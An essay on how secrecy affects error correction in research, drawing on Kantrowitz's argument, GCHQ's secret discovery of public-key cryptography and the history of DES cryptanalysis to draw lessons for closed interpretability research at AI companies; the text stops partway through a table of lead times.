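# Secrecy and research quality in cryptography and classified science: lessons for interpretability

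## How research corrects its errors, and why secrecy might interfere

Closed research is research whose results only people approved by the sponsoring organisation may read. Governments have funded much of it, including cryptanalysis (the study of how to break ciphers and other cryptographic systems) at codebreaking agencies and classified work at nuclear weapons laboratories. Classification legally restricts information to people with a security clearance. Open research is published so that anyone competent can read it, test it and build on it. Closed and open researchers have sometimes worked on the same problem in the same years, which allows some comparison of how well each group did.

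That comparison is newly useful because AI companies now keep some of their research secret, including findings about how their models work internally. Secrecy can protect a commercial lead or stop a dangerous technique from spreading. It may also make a research group slower to notice its mistakes and less able to attract good people. How much longer mistakes go unnoticed depends on how researchers normally find them.

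### A finding about rhymes

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts and activity. The field exists because nobody designs those parts. Developers design a training process, which sets the network's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually work backwards from the trained network. They break it into simpler components, hypothesise what each one does and how they interact, then test those hypotheses. The paper counts a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets a researcher predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. Researchers have no known correct explanation to check theirs against, so a plausible but wrong one can persist for a long time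 without causing any visible failure.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and according to Anthropic's plain-language summary, the researchers guessed that the model went word by word without much forethought. To test this, they built a substitute for part of the network from 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed those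 features and switched on one for "green", which affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined, but they warn that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

If Anthropic had kept this finding internal, outsiders would not have known to look at the line break. Openness can also be partial. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and a company can choose differently for each. Anthropic published the science of the rhyme finding but kept the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 30-million-feature substitute proprietary. A competent outsider can read the result and build on it but cannot rerun it, so by the definition above it is only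 partly open research.

### How an error comes to light

Error correction is how a research community finds and abandons its false results. Other researchers may criticise the reasoning behind a result, or replicate the study, repeating it independently to see whether the result holds. They may build on the result and find that the new work fails. Supporters of a rival theory may look for an observation that would disprove the result. Every study contains some errors, and science removes them through free disclosure and "widespread verification and criticism", according to a 1965 report by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that Quist quotes in *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work for US officials who classify documents.

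Criticism requires the least of any form of correction, only a text and a competent reader. In a follow-up to the rhyme finding, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the steering experiment on small open models, whose weights anyone can download. As Anthropic had, Jacopin found that it worked at only one position in the text, but the position was different, almost always the last token before the rhyme and never the line break. A reviewer of an early version objected that a change made just before the rhyme has a direct path to the output, so the experiment might only have located the position where changes have the most effect. Jacopin ran a control with randomly chosen features. These also had their effect at the last token in 25 of 30 draws, though it was far weaker, and Jacopin restated the claim more cautiously.

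Reviewers still miss many errors. In one experiment, researchers planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers and asked 607 reviewers to review them. The average reviewer found 2.6 of the nine, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives averages from 2.58 to 3.0 across the three papers.

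Closed research still allows criticism, but fewer people can provide it. Few people review a classified report, and Quist warns that possibly none of them has the expertise for an exacting review. Compartmentalisation, which limits each member of a secret project to the information their job requires, reduces the number of potential critics further. A scientist may be unable to discuss a problem even with a colleague in the same organisation who holds the same clearance. Quist also expects standards to slip gradually in a field that lacks first-rate outside review. These points rest on the judgement of experienced scientists and officials, and Quist gives no count of errors in classified and unclassified reports.

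Replication is more demanding, because it needs materials as well as a text. *Efficient Scientific Self-Correction in Times of Crisis* calls it the main mechanism of self-correction and notes that it takes a lot of time and money. For the rhyme finding, outsiders could not do it in the strict sense, so they did the next best thing and looked for the same behaviour in open models:

- Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, applied simpler measures to 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights and reported evidence of implicit planning, with internal mechanisms that parallel those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
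- Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that altering rhyme features changed the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models, those with 8 to 14 billion weights. They did not find that these models shape the earlier words of the line to lead up to the rhyme, which Anthropic had reported for its own model.
- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, simple predictors trained on a network's internal activity, to guess the coming rhyme. Activity at the line break was distinctly informative only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.
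- Jacopin, working with models of under 3 billion weights, found nothing at the line break by any test. Replacing the model's entire internal state there with the state from a poem that rhymed differently moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 with no intervention.

The last three results fit together if planning at the line break appears only in larger models, so Jacopin explicitly treats the negative result as a limit on the finding, not a refutation. Maar and colleagues see planning in smaller models too, but they measure it differently. This is a healthy amount of checking for a claim about couplets, but nobody outside Anthropic has checked the original claim, about Claude 3.5 Haiku, end to end. Ameisen is also an author of the original study, so one of the four checks is less independent than it looks. Jacopin also noticed that the original gives no figure for the strength of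 the steering, a setting whose best value ranged from 1 to 25 across Jacopin's own experiments. An outsider could only report that the number was missing, while a colleague could have asked for it.

If Anthropic had kept the finding secret, none of these four papers could have tested it. Anthropic's staff could still have tried to replicate it, and in one respect more easily, since they have the weights. But they would probably have used the same tools and habits of analysis, and an error that comes from a tool will recur when the same tool is used again.

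Using a result can expose errors that nobody was looking for. Suppose a company trusted the rhyme finding and built a monitor that reads a model's plans before the model acts on them. If the monitor kept failing, engineers would start to doubt the finding. Closed research can still be tested this way, and an organisation that depends on its own results has good reason to take failures seriously. But closed research puts results to fewer kinds of use, because it excludes outsiders, who use results for purposes the discoverer never had in mind. Quist's example is the use of X-rays to treat cancer.

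Rivals are the hardest part of error correction for a closed organisation to supply. Scientists often cling to their earlier findings. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* gathers statements from 13 psychology researchers who had lost confidence in one of their own published results, and its wider survey found that such doubts are common among scientists but rarely made public. Correction therefore often needs someone else who wants the result to be wrong and can dispute it without the approval of the author's employer. Inside one organisation, a potential rival shares a manager and a budget with the author.

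Openness does not guarantee that errors get corrected. *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* warns that correction does not always happen by default, and *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* reports that replication studies are very rare, at least in behavioural research. Researchers can also correct their own errors while their work is still secret. Anthropic's researchers expected to find improvisation, but their own experiments changed their minds before any outsider had read the work.

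### Readers and blind spots: an illustration

To illustrate how much the number of critics might matter, suppose that each reader independently has a 0.05 probability (an invented figure) of catching a given flaw. The flaw then survives *n* readers with probability 0.95ⁿ.

Now suppose that all the readers trained at the same institution, and that 20% of flaws are invisible to anyone with that training. The other 80% are as likely to be caught as before, so the probability that a flaw survives becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ.

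| Readers | Flaw survives, no shared blind spot | Flaw survives, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 68% |
| 50 | 8% | 26% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 20% |

The blind spot makes little difference when there are few readers, because most flaws get through anyway. As the organisation hires more insiders, the blind spot becomes the limiting factor, and at least 20% of flaws survive however many it adds. Thirty-two outside readers without the blind spot would be enough on their own to bring that share below 20%.

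Real detection rates need not be as low as 0.05. Reviewers in the medical experiment caught about 29% of the planted errors. If each reader had a 29% chance of catching any given flaw, the flaw would survive ten independent readers only about 3% of the time. But the average would also be 29% if every reviewer caught the same 29% of errors and missed the rest, and then extra reviewers would catch nothing more. Whenever some flaws are harder to see than others, extra readers help less than the average suggests, and the shared blind spot is the extreme case.

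The calculation leaves out several things that favour closed research. Publishing a paper does not guarantee 200 careful readers, and many papers get very few. Outsiders who learned from the same textbooks also share blind spots. A large secret agency may employ more specialists in a subject than all the universities together, in which case the approved readers outnumber the public ones.

### Kerckhoffs's principle, and what it leaves open

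Cryptographers have a famous rule that sounds like an argument for publishing. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers, the second of which was that a system must not require secrecy and that an enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cryptographic system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Users can replace a stolen key quickly, but if security depended on the design, its theft would mean a new system for everybody.

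Kerckhoffs's principle sets an engineering standard, which a designer can meet without showing the design to anyone. The claim that publication improves research is separate. It concerns how communities find mistakes, and it could be false even in a field where Kerckhoffs's principle holds perfectly. People do confuse the two. In *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argue that open discussion of algorithms exposes weaknesses their designers had not thought of. They cite Kerckhoffs in support, although the sentence they quote is about theft by an enemy. Their claim about open discussion may well be right, but it needs its own evidence.

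In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, Schneier (2002) argues that publication benefits modern cryptography because the field meets two conditions. Many people are able and willing to evaluate a published system, and many others on the same side need to build such systems and can learn from the mistakes. Publication offered little in Kerckhoffs's day because no large community could analyse ciphers. Missile guidance fails the second condition, because few friendly readers could use the information but potential enemies could. According to Schneier, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and code-making organisation, historically withheld its cryptographic details to deny its expertise to Cold War enemies, not because secrecy made the ciphers stronger.

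Interpretability raises the same two questions. A company might find that a safety check stops working once people know how it operates. That would be a reason to keep the check secret, but it wouldn't be evidence that the finding behind the check is correct.

### Kantrowitz's case against secrecy

The best-known general argument that secrecy damages research comes from Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who spent much of his career on military technology. He solved the problem of getting missile warheads back through the atmosphere without burning up, and founded the Avco Everett Research Laboratory. The title of his essay, *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz 1989), comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. The essay uses "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. Openness also helps adversaries, but Kantrowitz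 argues that the open society gains more than they do in a long peacetime rivalry over military technology. He exempts operational secrets such as the positions of submarines.

He starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's picture of science as trial and the elimination of error, and argues that secrecy slows both. Trying an unexpected idea requires people who will listen to it. People in a hierarchy seldom will, so the usual solution is to win support outside the hierarchy first. Secrecy mostly prevents this, whether the inventor works inside or outside the project.

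Kantrowitz distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Correcting a cherished error always involves a fight. In open science, the fight takes place in meetings and journals, where technically competent outsiders can take part. A secret project has no such outsiders to appeal to, so the dispute becomes political and the stronger party wins, though everyone still uses technical language. Secrecy does the most damage to ambitious projects. Small improvements need little new knowledge and good planning will deliver them, but the pace of a large advance depends on how quickly the project recognises its false starts.

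Secrecy can also affect how leaders make technical decisions. The leaders of a contested government programme need allies, and a purely technical choice may determine whether money goes to Ohio or to Texas. Admitting a technical weakness may cost the programme its budget. If the work is unclassified, criticism from outside scientists pushes the leaders back towards the technical merits, but classification removes that pressure.

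Secrecy also hides waste. Kantrowitz quotes a 1982 executive order in which President Reagan forbade officials to use classification to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. He remarks that issuing such an order amounts to telling inefficient people not to conceal their inefficiency, and he reads the list as a guide to what people use secrecy for.

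In the last step of the argument, Kantrowitz calls corruption a progressive disease. People see a colleague use secrecy for advancement, notice that it worked and went unpunished, and do the same. As the practice becomes normal, it gets harder to police and spreads faster. On this view, the harm from secrecy grows with every year that an organisation stays secret.

Kantrowitz's main concession is that secrecy can strengthen a country in an emergency. If decay takes time, a new organisation can be secret for a while without suffering much from it. His examples are the scientific organisations created at the start of the Second World War, whose recruits brought standards of conduct that ruled out abusing secrecy for personal gain. The success of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, is therefore not evidence against his argument. He believed the result would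 have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with a mature system of secrecy.

Kantrowitz's modest remedy was to run cheap, unclassified academic programmes alongside the secret ones and independent of them. Cryptography was his model. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, had objected that open research by a handful of mathematicians might alert other countries to the weakness of their codes. Kantrowitz saw an admission in this, since if the NSA expected foreign secret services to miss what a small open group would find, the NSA might be missing things too. The inference is looser than he makes it sound, because Inman could consistently have thought that foreign services were weak, that academics were good enough to help them, and that the NSA was ahead of both.

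### Replies to Kantrowitz

Readers who debated the essay online in 2020 accepted much of its account of how secrecy does harm, but they questioned how large the harm is and whether it grows. One complaint was that the essay offers few concrete examples and fewer sources for a conclusion that academics are inclined to like anyway. Kantrowitz knew both weaknesses. He tells his readers that researchers, himself included, start with a strong bias towards openness, and in *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, a profile in the magazine Reason, he said he would like to know the history of secrecy better so that he could make the case better. More cases would not easily settle the matter because of a selection effect. Secret failures and successes may both stay secret, so the cases we can see may differ from those we cannot.

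Private companies are a counterexample to the idea that secrecy damages an organisation's judgement. They seldom show a product to the public while developing it, yet they produce a great deal of successful technology in open societies. Kantrowitz offers a partial explanation, since he distrusts operations that escape both public scrutiny and the control of the market. A firm with bad secret research eventually sells a bad product, and customers notice. But the market offers little protection against wrong interpretability findings, because customers buy the model and can be happy with it even if the company's explanation of how it works is wrong.

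Some of the debaters thought the choice between openness and secrecy was too coarse. Selective disclosure, where researchers share a result with people likely to use it well and withhold it from people likely to misuse it, might work better than either. In many fields this would mean ordinary publication, because nobody would misuse the result or those who would already know it. In computer security, the finder of a flaw tells the manufacturer first and publishes later, though the delay also keeps the information from other people trying to defend their systems. The reader calculation suggests that a few dozen well-chosen outsiders could supply much of the scrutiny needed to correct errors that secrecy would otherwise remove. They would need different training, however, and an organisation picking its own critics may not pick such people.

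The most important disagreement is over whether the cost of secrecy grows with time. If secrecy imposes a steady yearly cost in lost criticism and waste, an organisation can reasonably stay secret for as long as the benefit is larger. If the cost keeps growing, as Kantrowitz holds, it will eventually exceed the benefit however large the early gains, and those gains will tempt the organisation to stay secret past that point. One participant pointed out that the NSA and many defence contractors had worked in secret for decades, and that a glance at their output in the 1950s and the 1980s does not suggest a dramatic decline. Larger budgets could have masked a decline, as the same participant acknowledged, but the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that decay is inevitable.

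That seems right, and Kantrowitz's mechanism still holds as an account of how secrecy harms research, though his claim that the harm grows remains unproven. Wartime crash programmes cannot decide the question, because both views predict that they can succeed. A run of major discoveries from an institution that had already been secret for a generation would count against Kantrowitz. Government cryptanalysis is the obvious place to look for one, since government cryptanalysts reached some important results years before academics did.

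## Discoveries made twice, by secret and by academic cryptographers

By 1970 the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's codebreaking agency, had worked in secret for half a century. Over the next four years, three of its staff worked out much of what academics published from 1976 as public-key cryptography, which now protects most online payments. That is hard to explain if secrecy had been steadily degrading the agency, as Kantrowitz's theory predicts. But GCHQ did little with the discovery, and the academics who made it later saw a use that the first discoverers had missed.

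### Encryption without a shared secret

In a conventional cipher, the sender and the recipient must share a secret key before they start. By the 1960s, armed forces needed so many keys that managing them had become a serious burden. James Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone at GCHQ, himself included, thought a shared key was unavoidable. They assumed that a recipient needed some secret knowledge to read a message that an eavesdropper couldn't. Ellis changed his mind when he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report, whose unknown author proposed that the recipient of a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear speech buried in noise, but the recipient knew exactly what noise he had added and could subtract it. The callers needed no shared secret, because the recipient took part in the encryption.

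Ellis wondered in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that they could. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in an enormous table and openly sends the entry, *x*. The sender looks up *x* and the message together in a second table and sends back that entry, *z*. The recipient then looks up *z* and *k* together in a third table, which was compiled so that the entry there is the original message. Anyone may own copies of all three tables. If they are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who sees *x* cannot work out *k*. In modern terms, *x* is a public key and *k* is a private one.

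Nobody could build such tables, since the first one would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries (Cocks 2008, *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*). *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis's classified report of January 1970, therefore proved that a solution existed without showing how to make one. GCHQ's chief mathematician was impressed and saw no objection in principle, but could not think of a way to implement it. Mathematicians and engineers studied the problem for the next three years but made no progress, and some of them thought the idea was crazy.

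Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after abandoning a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he had been there about six weeks when his mentor, Nick Patterson, described the problem to him in purely mathematical terms. He solved it at home that evening. Cocks thinks it helped that he was new and hadn't realised how many people had already failed.

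He needed an operation that is easy to do and hard to undo, and chose the multiplication of two large prime numbers. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, gives the following method:

1. The recipient picks primes *p* and *q*, such that *p* does not divide *q* − 1 and *q* does not divide *p* − 1, and openly sends their product *N*.
2. The sender raises the message *C* to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder, *D*.
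3. The recipient finds a number *p′* for which *p* × *p′* is one more than a multiple of *q* − 1, and a number *q′* for which *q* × *q′* is one more than a multiple of *p* − 1. Dividing *D* to the power *p′* by *q* gives the remainder of *C* on division by *q*. Dividing *D* to the power *q′* by *p* gives the remainder of *C* on division by *p*. The two remainders together determine *C*.

If *p* = 5 and *q* = 7, then *N* = 35. To send the message 2, the sender computes 2³⁵ = 34,359,738,368, divides it by 35, and sends the remainder, 18. The recipient finds *p′* = 5, since 5 × 5 = 25 is one more than a multiple of 6, and *q′* = 3, since 7 × 3 = 21 is one more than a multiple of 4. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 leaves 2, and dividing 18³ by 5 also leaves 2. The only number below 35 that leaves 2 in both cases is 2, so the message is 2. To decrypt it the same way, an eavesdropper must first factor *N*, which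 is trivial for 35 but very hard for a number hundreds of digits long.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described nearly the same system in April 1977, and it became known as RSA. The sender raises the message to a power *e*, which can be any number that shares no factor with (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). The recipient decrypts with a power *d*, chosen so that *d* × *e* is one more than a multiple of (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Setting *e* = *N* gives Cocks's scheme. In the example, (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 24, and *d* can be 11, because 35 × 11 = 385 is one more than 16 × 24. Dividing 18¹¹ by 35 again leaves a remainder of 2.

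Ellis called the differences between the two systems superficial, but RSA's freedom to choose *e* has a practical benefit, since encryption with a small *e* takes much less computation. Cocks had already found a faster way to decrypt, using two small calculations in place of one large one, which later became a standard technique for RSA.

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, added two more schemes in 1974. In the second, both parties know a number *x* and a large number *q*. One party picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *x* to the power *a* is divided by *q*. The other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and again takes the remainder. Both get the remainder of *x* to the power *ab*, which they can use as an ordinary key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in November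 1976, except that they required *q* to be prime.

GCHQ announced all this only in 1997, but private records that other people made much earlier support its dates. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history article for the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, describes an internal memorandum of October 1976 that credits a secret 1974 paper by Williamson. Diffie also accepts that GCHQ made the discoveries in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

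GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to a practical scheme, while academics took about ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's presentation of the general idea, in June 1976, to RSA. Diffie and Hellman had their own key exchange even sooner. One pair of cases can't establish a rate, but Cocks needed only a single evening once somebody had put the question to him in the right form. Most of GCHQ's delay therefore seems to have been the time it took for the question to reach him, and publication puts a question to many more people at once.

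### What GCHQ did with the discovery

Schneier (1998) argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ found the mathematics of public-key cryptography but never understood its significance. An army distributes keys down its chain of command, and its soldiers rarely need to send secure messages to strangers. He concluded that the British had not seen their discovery as a solution to key management and had not thought of digital signatures.

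He was wrong about the keys, since Ellis and Cocks both say the burden of key management was the reason for starting the research. GCHQ also seriously considered building the system, and preferred Williamson's version for engineering reasons. But it would have needed special hardware and run very slowly, and GCHQ dropped it because the purpose was to save money. Cocks still thinks that was the correct decision at the time. Commercial products did not appear until about 1985, eight years after RSA became public, so academics and companies had to wait for better hardware too.

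Schneier seems to have been right about signatures. A digital signature lets anyone check who sent a message. The sender transforms the message with a private key, which no one else can do, and anyone can reverse the transformation with the public key. Cocks's scheme could already do this. The recipient, who knows *p* and *q*, can find a number that gives a chosen message when raised to the power *N*, and everyone else can check the result with *N* alone. Yet Cocks writes that GCHQ's reactions to the new schemes included concern about authentication, and that Diffie and Hellman's first paper showed Ellis the solution.

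GCHQ's researchers also had no way to settle whether their methods were secure. In August 1976, Williamson (1976) wrote in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that his method was secure. Two years earlier, in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, he had dismissed the same worry, remarking that every method of encryption depends on nobody finding a good way to break it. Both remarks were fair. Academics couldn't prove security either, but once the methods were public, many people tried to break them. Cocks lists a long series of published attacks on systems that used small exponents and on devices whose calculation times revealed the key.

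The same scrutiny also eliminated bad ideas. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a public-key system based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers from a list add up to a given total. Shamir showed how to break it in 1982. Ellis admits that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated the knapsack schemes, but he points out that they are weak, and missing them did GCHQ no harm.

Information passed mainly from academic cryptographers to secret ones, and not very efficiently. In July 1976 Ellis read Diffie and Hellman's first paper and told colleagues, in a classified report, that the pair had little idea how to turn their concept into a working system, but Diffie and Hellman did so the following month. Cocks learned about RSA from an article in *Scientific American* that he happened to read over lunch. When Diffie travelled to Cheltenham in 1982 and asked how Ellis had come to invent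 non-secret encryption, Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it. In a memorandum on the meeting, which Bomgardner quotes, Ellis noted with satisfaction that he had gained some knowledge and given away practically none.

### Differences that cancel the key

A second pair of discoveries concerns how to break ciphers. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key. Each block goes through 16 rounds, and each round combines half of the block with some of the key bits and feeds the result into eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for the S-boxes' contents.

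DES combines message bits with key bits using XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. An attacker who doesn't know the key therefore doesn't know what enters an S-box. But an attacker who can have two messages encrypted, and chooses how they differ, knows how the two S-box inputs differ. Suppose the relevant six bits are 010110 in one message and 100010 in the other, a difference of 110100. With key bits 011001, the S-box receives 001111 and 111011, which also differ by 110100. Any other key gives the same difference, because XORing both sets of message bits with the same key bits changes them in the same places.

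That knowledge is useful because, for a given input difference, an S-box produces some output differences more often than others. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example with the same input difference, 110100. The 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs with that difference. If the outputs were random, each of the 16 possible output differences would appear in about two pairs. For the S-box in the example, only eight output differences occur, and one of them, 0010, appears in eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who sees 0010 can infer that one of those eight pairs went in, which reduces the candidates for the six key bits from 64 to 16.

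In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker sees only what comes out after the last round, so the attack needs a pattern of differences that has a reasonable chance of surviving many rounds. The probabilities at each step multiply, and the designers of DES used this to make such patterns unlikely to survive. They required that, in each S-box, no input difference lead to the same output difference in more than eight of the 32 pairs of inputs with that difference. Every S-box that a pattern passes through therefore cuts its probability to a quarter or less. Other rules forced patterns to pass through many S-boxes.

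An attacker's best remaining pattern uses three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. The three boxes have to turn their input differences into no output difference, which happens with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, says that they ordered the S-boxes to make this pattern as improbable as possible. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), Biham and Shamir, the two Israeli cryptographers who published the technique, show how to break all 16 rounds. Their attack needs the pattern to hold for only twelve rounds, six of which involve the three S-boxes. The probability of this is (1/234)⁶, or about 1 in 2⁴⁷, and the attack needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages. The attacker would have to get the target's own machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text, so Coppersmith reasonably regards the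 attack as infeasible.

IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". According to Coppersmith, discussions with the NSA led to a decision not to publish the design criteria, because they would have revealed a technique that works against many ciphers and so reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. The silence led many people to suspect that the designers were hiding a trap door. Outsiders reconstructed several of the criteria by studying the S-boxes, but nobody published the general technique until 1990. Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to press, Coppersmith told them what his team had known. When they asked whether this was the strongest attack on DES his team knew, he refused to answer.

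Biham and Shamir's results suggest that IBM's knowledge was valuable. They found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. They also applied the technique to other designs, including the ciphers FEAL, Khafre, REDOC-II and LOKI and the hash functions Snefru and N-Hash, which reduce messages of any length to short fingerprints, and found many of them weak. The designers of these weak systems had not known about an attack that IBM had guarded against years before, so anyone who relied on their work was less secure. If the NSA wanted to read traffic protected by weak foreign ciphers, that was presumably one reason to keep the attack secret.

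### An attack the designers seem to have missed

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a cryptographer at Mitsubishi, found a stronger attack on DES, called linear cryptanalysis. It looks for relations between selected bits of the message, the encrypted text and the key that hold slightly more or less than half the time. Suppose the XOR of certain message and ciphertext bits equals the XOR of certain key bits 51% of the time. The attacker collects messages with their encryptions and measures how often the XOR of the message and ciphertext bits is 0. This share will tend towards 51% if the XOR of the key bits is 0, and towards 49% if it is 1. With 10,000 messages, an attacker who guesses 0 when the share is above 50% and 1 when it is below will be right about 98% of the time. A bias half as large requires four times as many messages for the same accuracy.

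The method needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis, according to Coppersmith's figures, and the attacker does not have to choose the text. It was still harder to carry out against DES than trying every key.

Coppersmith's list of design criteria is the best evidence on whether the IBM team knew about Matsui's attack. One criterion was that no XOR of an S-box's input bits should match any single output bit much more or much less than half the time. That gives partial protection against the attack. Applying the rule to every combination of output bits would have given much better protection, since the attacker can use combinations too. As far as Coppersmith remembers, the team never adopted the stronger rule, and he recommends it for future ciphers.

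The designers of DES took great care over differential cryptanalysis, and even dealt with the single pattern most useful to an attacker. Their rule for linear relations was sensible but weaker. If they had known about linear cryptanalysis, they would probably have adopted a stricter one. They may have known of the attack and judged the weaker rule sufficient, or the NSA may have known and said nothing. But the simplest reading is that the designers, who were about sixteen years ahead of outsiders on differential cryptanalysis, didn't know about a closely related attack that an outsider later found.

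Outsiders also recognized early, without secret knowledge, that the most practical weakness of DES was its short key. Diffie and Hellman calculated that a machine costing $20 million could try all 2⁵⁶ keys in about a day, at around $5,000 per key found. Several researchers proposed lengthening the key, but the government left it at 56 bits.

### An NSA employee at an academic conference

Outsiders rarely see the NSA's view of academic cryptographers, but the March 1994 issue of its internal newsletter, *Cryptolog*, gives one employee's opinion of Eurocrypt '92, an academic conference held in Hungary. The unnamed reviewer thought three of the last four sessions were worthless, and wrote that one talk covered "a silly topic which brings joy to combinatorists and yawns to everyone else". The reviewer read something else during the session on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that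 they know a secret without revealing it, and reported enjoying the talks more than usual.

The reviewer thought the scholarship was extremely good but that outsiders were working on questions far from the NSA's own, and could hardly imagine a better outcome for the agency. Several prominent cryptographers, including Shamir and Rivest, had stayed away, and the reviewer hoped they had run out of ideas or taken up another subject. This is an unusual attitude for a scientist to take toward other people's work, but an agency that breaks ciphers gains when outside researchers neglect ciphers, so it has little reason to tell them when they are on the wrong track.

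Some of the report's judgements have aged badly. Matsui and a colleague had presented a new attack on FEAL at the conference, an early step towards linear cryptanalysis, but the reviewer wrote that there had been no novel cryptanalysis of old designs. In a short paragraph on the attack, the reviewer remarked that it had become popular to pick on FEAL and noted that the attack seemed to need quite a bit less text than earlier ones. It broke the four-round version with five messages and their encryptions, while Biham and Shamir's own attack of the same general kind had needed about 100,000. They called the new attack much better. By the time the review appeared in print, Matsui had applied his methods to DES.

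The reviewer took more interest in a talk about MD5, a widely used hash function designed by Rivest. Thomas Berson had shown how to apply differential cryptanalysis to a single round of MD5. The reviewer admired the analysis but predicted that it would not lead to a revision of MD5, seeing no reason to think that anyone could attack consecutive rounds together. Within a few years, academics had found much more serious attacks. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, pointed out the passage in a comment on Aaronson's blog post about the review, *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?* Barak argued that the NSA should have been far ahead on hash functions because it probably had many more people working on them than the universities did. In this passage, at least, the agency does not appear to have foreseen the attacks.

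The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the researchers whom the reviewer mocked as philosophers had introduced zero-knowledge proofs and a theory of pseudorandomness in the decade before the conference. Three of them later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Their ideas even persuaded Cocks, GCHQ's former chief mathematician, who by 2008 was calling proofs of security a fundamental part of the subject and saying that a cryptosystem needs one to gain acceptance.

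One scathing trip report may not prove much. Aaronson reads it as the griping of one opinionated and probably bored person. The lead article in the same issue expressed concern about the growing mathematical sophistication of cryptographers outside the agency, so the reviewer's complacency was not universal. Compartmentalisation may also have kept the reviewer from knowing what colleagues had discovered about MD5. A talk can also be excellent science but of no use to the NSA, a distinction the reviewer drew more than once.

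The report is better evidence of how members of a closed research community read open research. The reviewer judged talks by their usefulness to the agency's present work and admitted to finding many of the methods mystifying. Someone who judges research this way will notice results that already matter but may well overlook results that will soon become important.

The report also gives some evidence of what the NSA knew. It says that Shamir introduced differential cryptanalysis "outside", which suggests that people inside already had it. It names Cocks as the first inventor of RSA, three years before GCHQ did so publicly, and calls this a poorly kept secret.

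### How far ahead

Lead time is the number of years between a secret discovery and the same discovery in the open literature. The table lists lead times for the main cases and includes two discoveries that nobody is known to have made earlier in secret.

| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
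| Public-key encryption based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange using powers | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 2 years |
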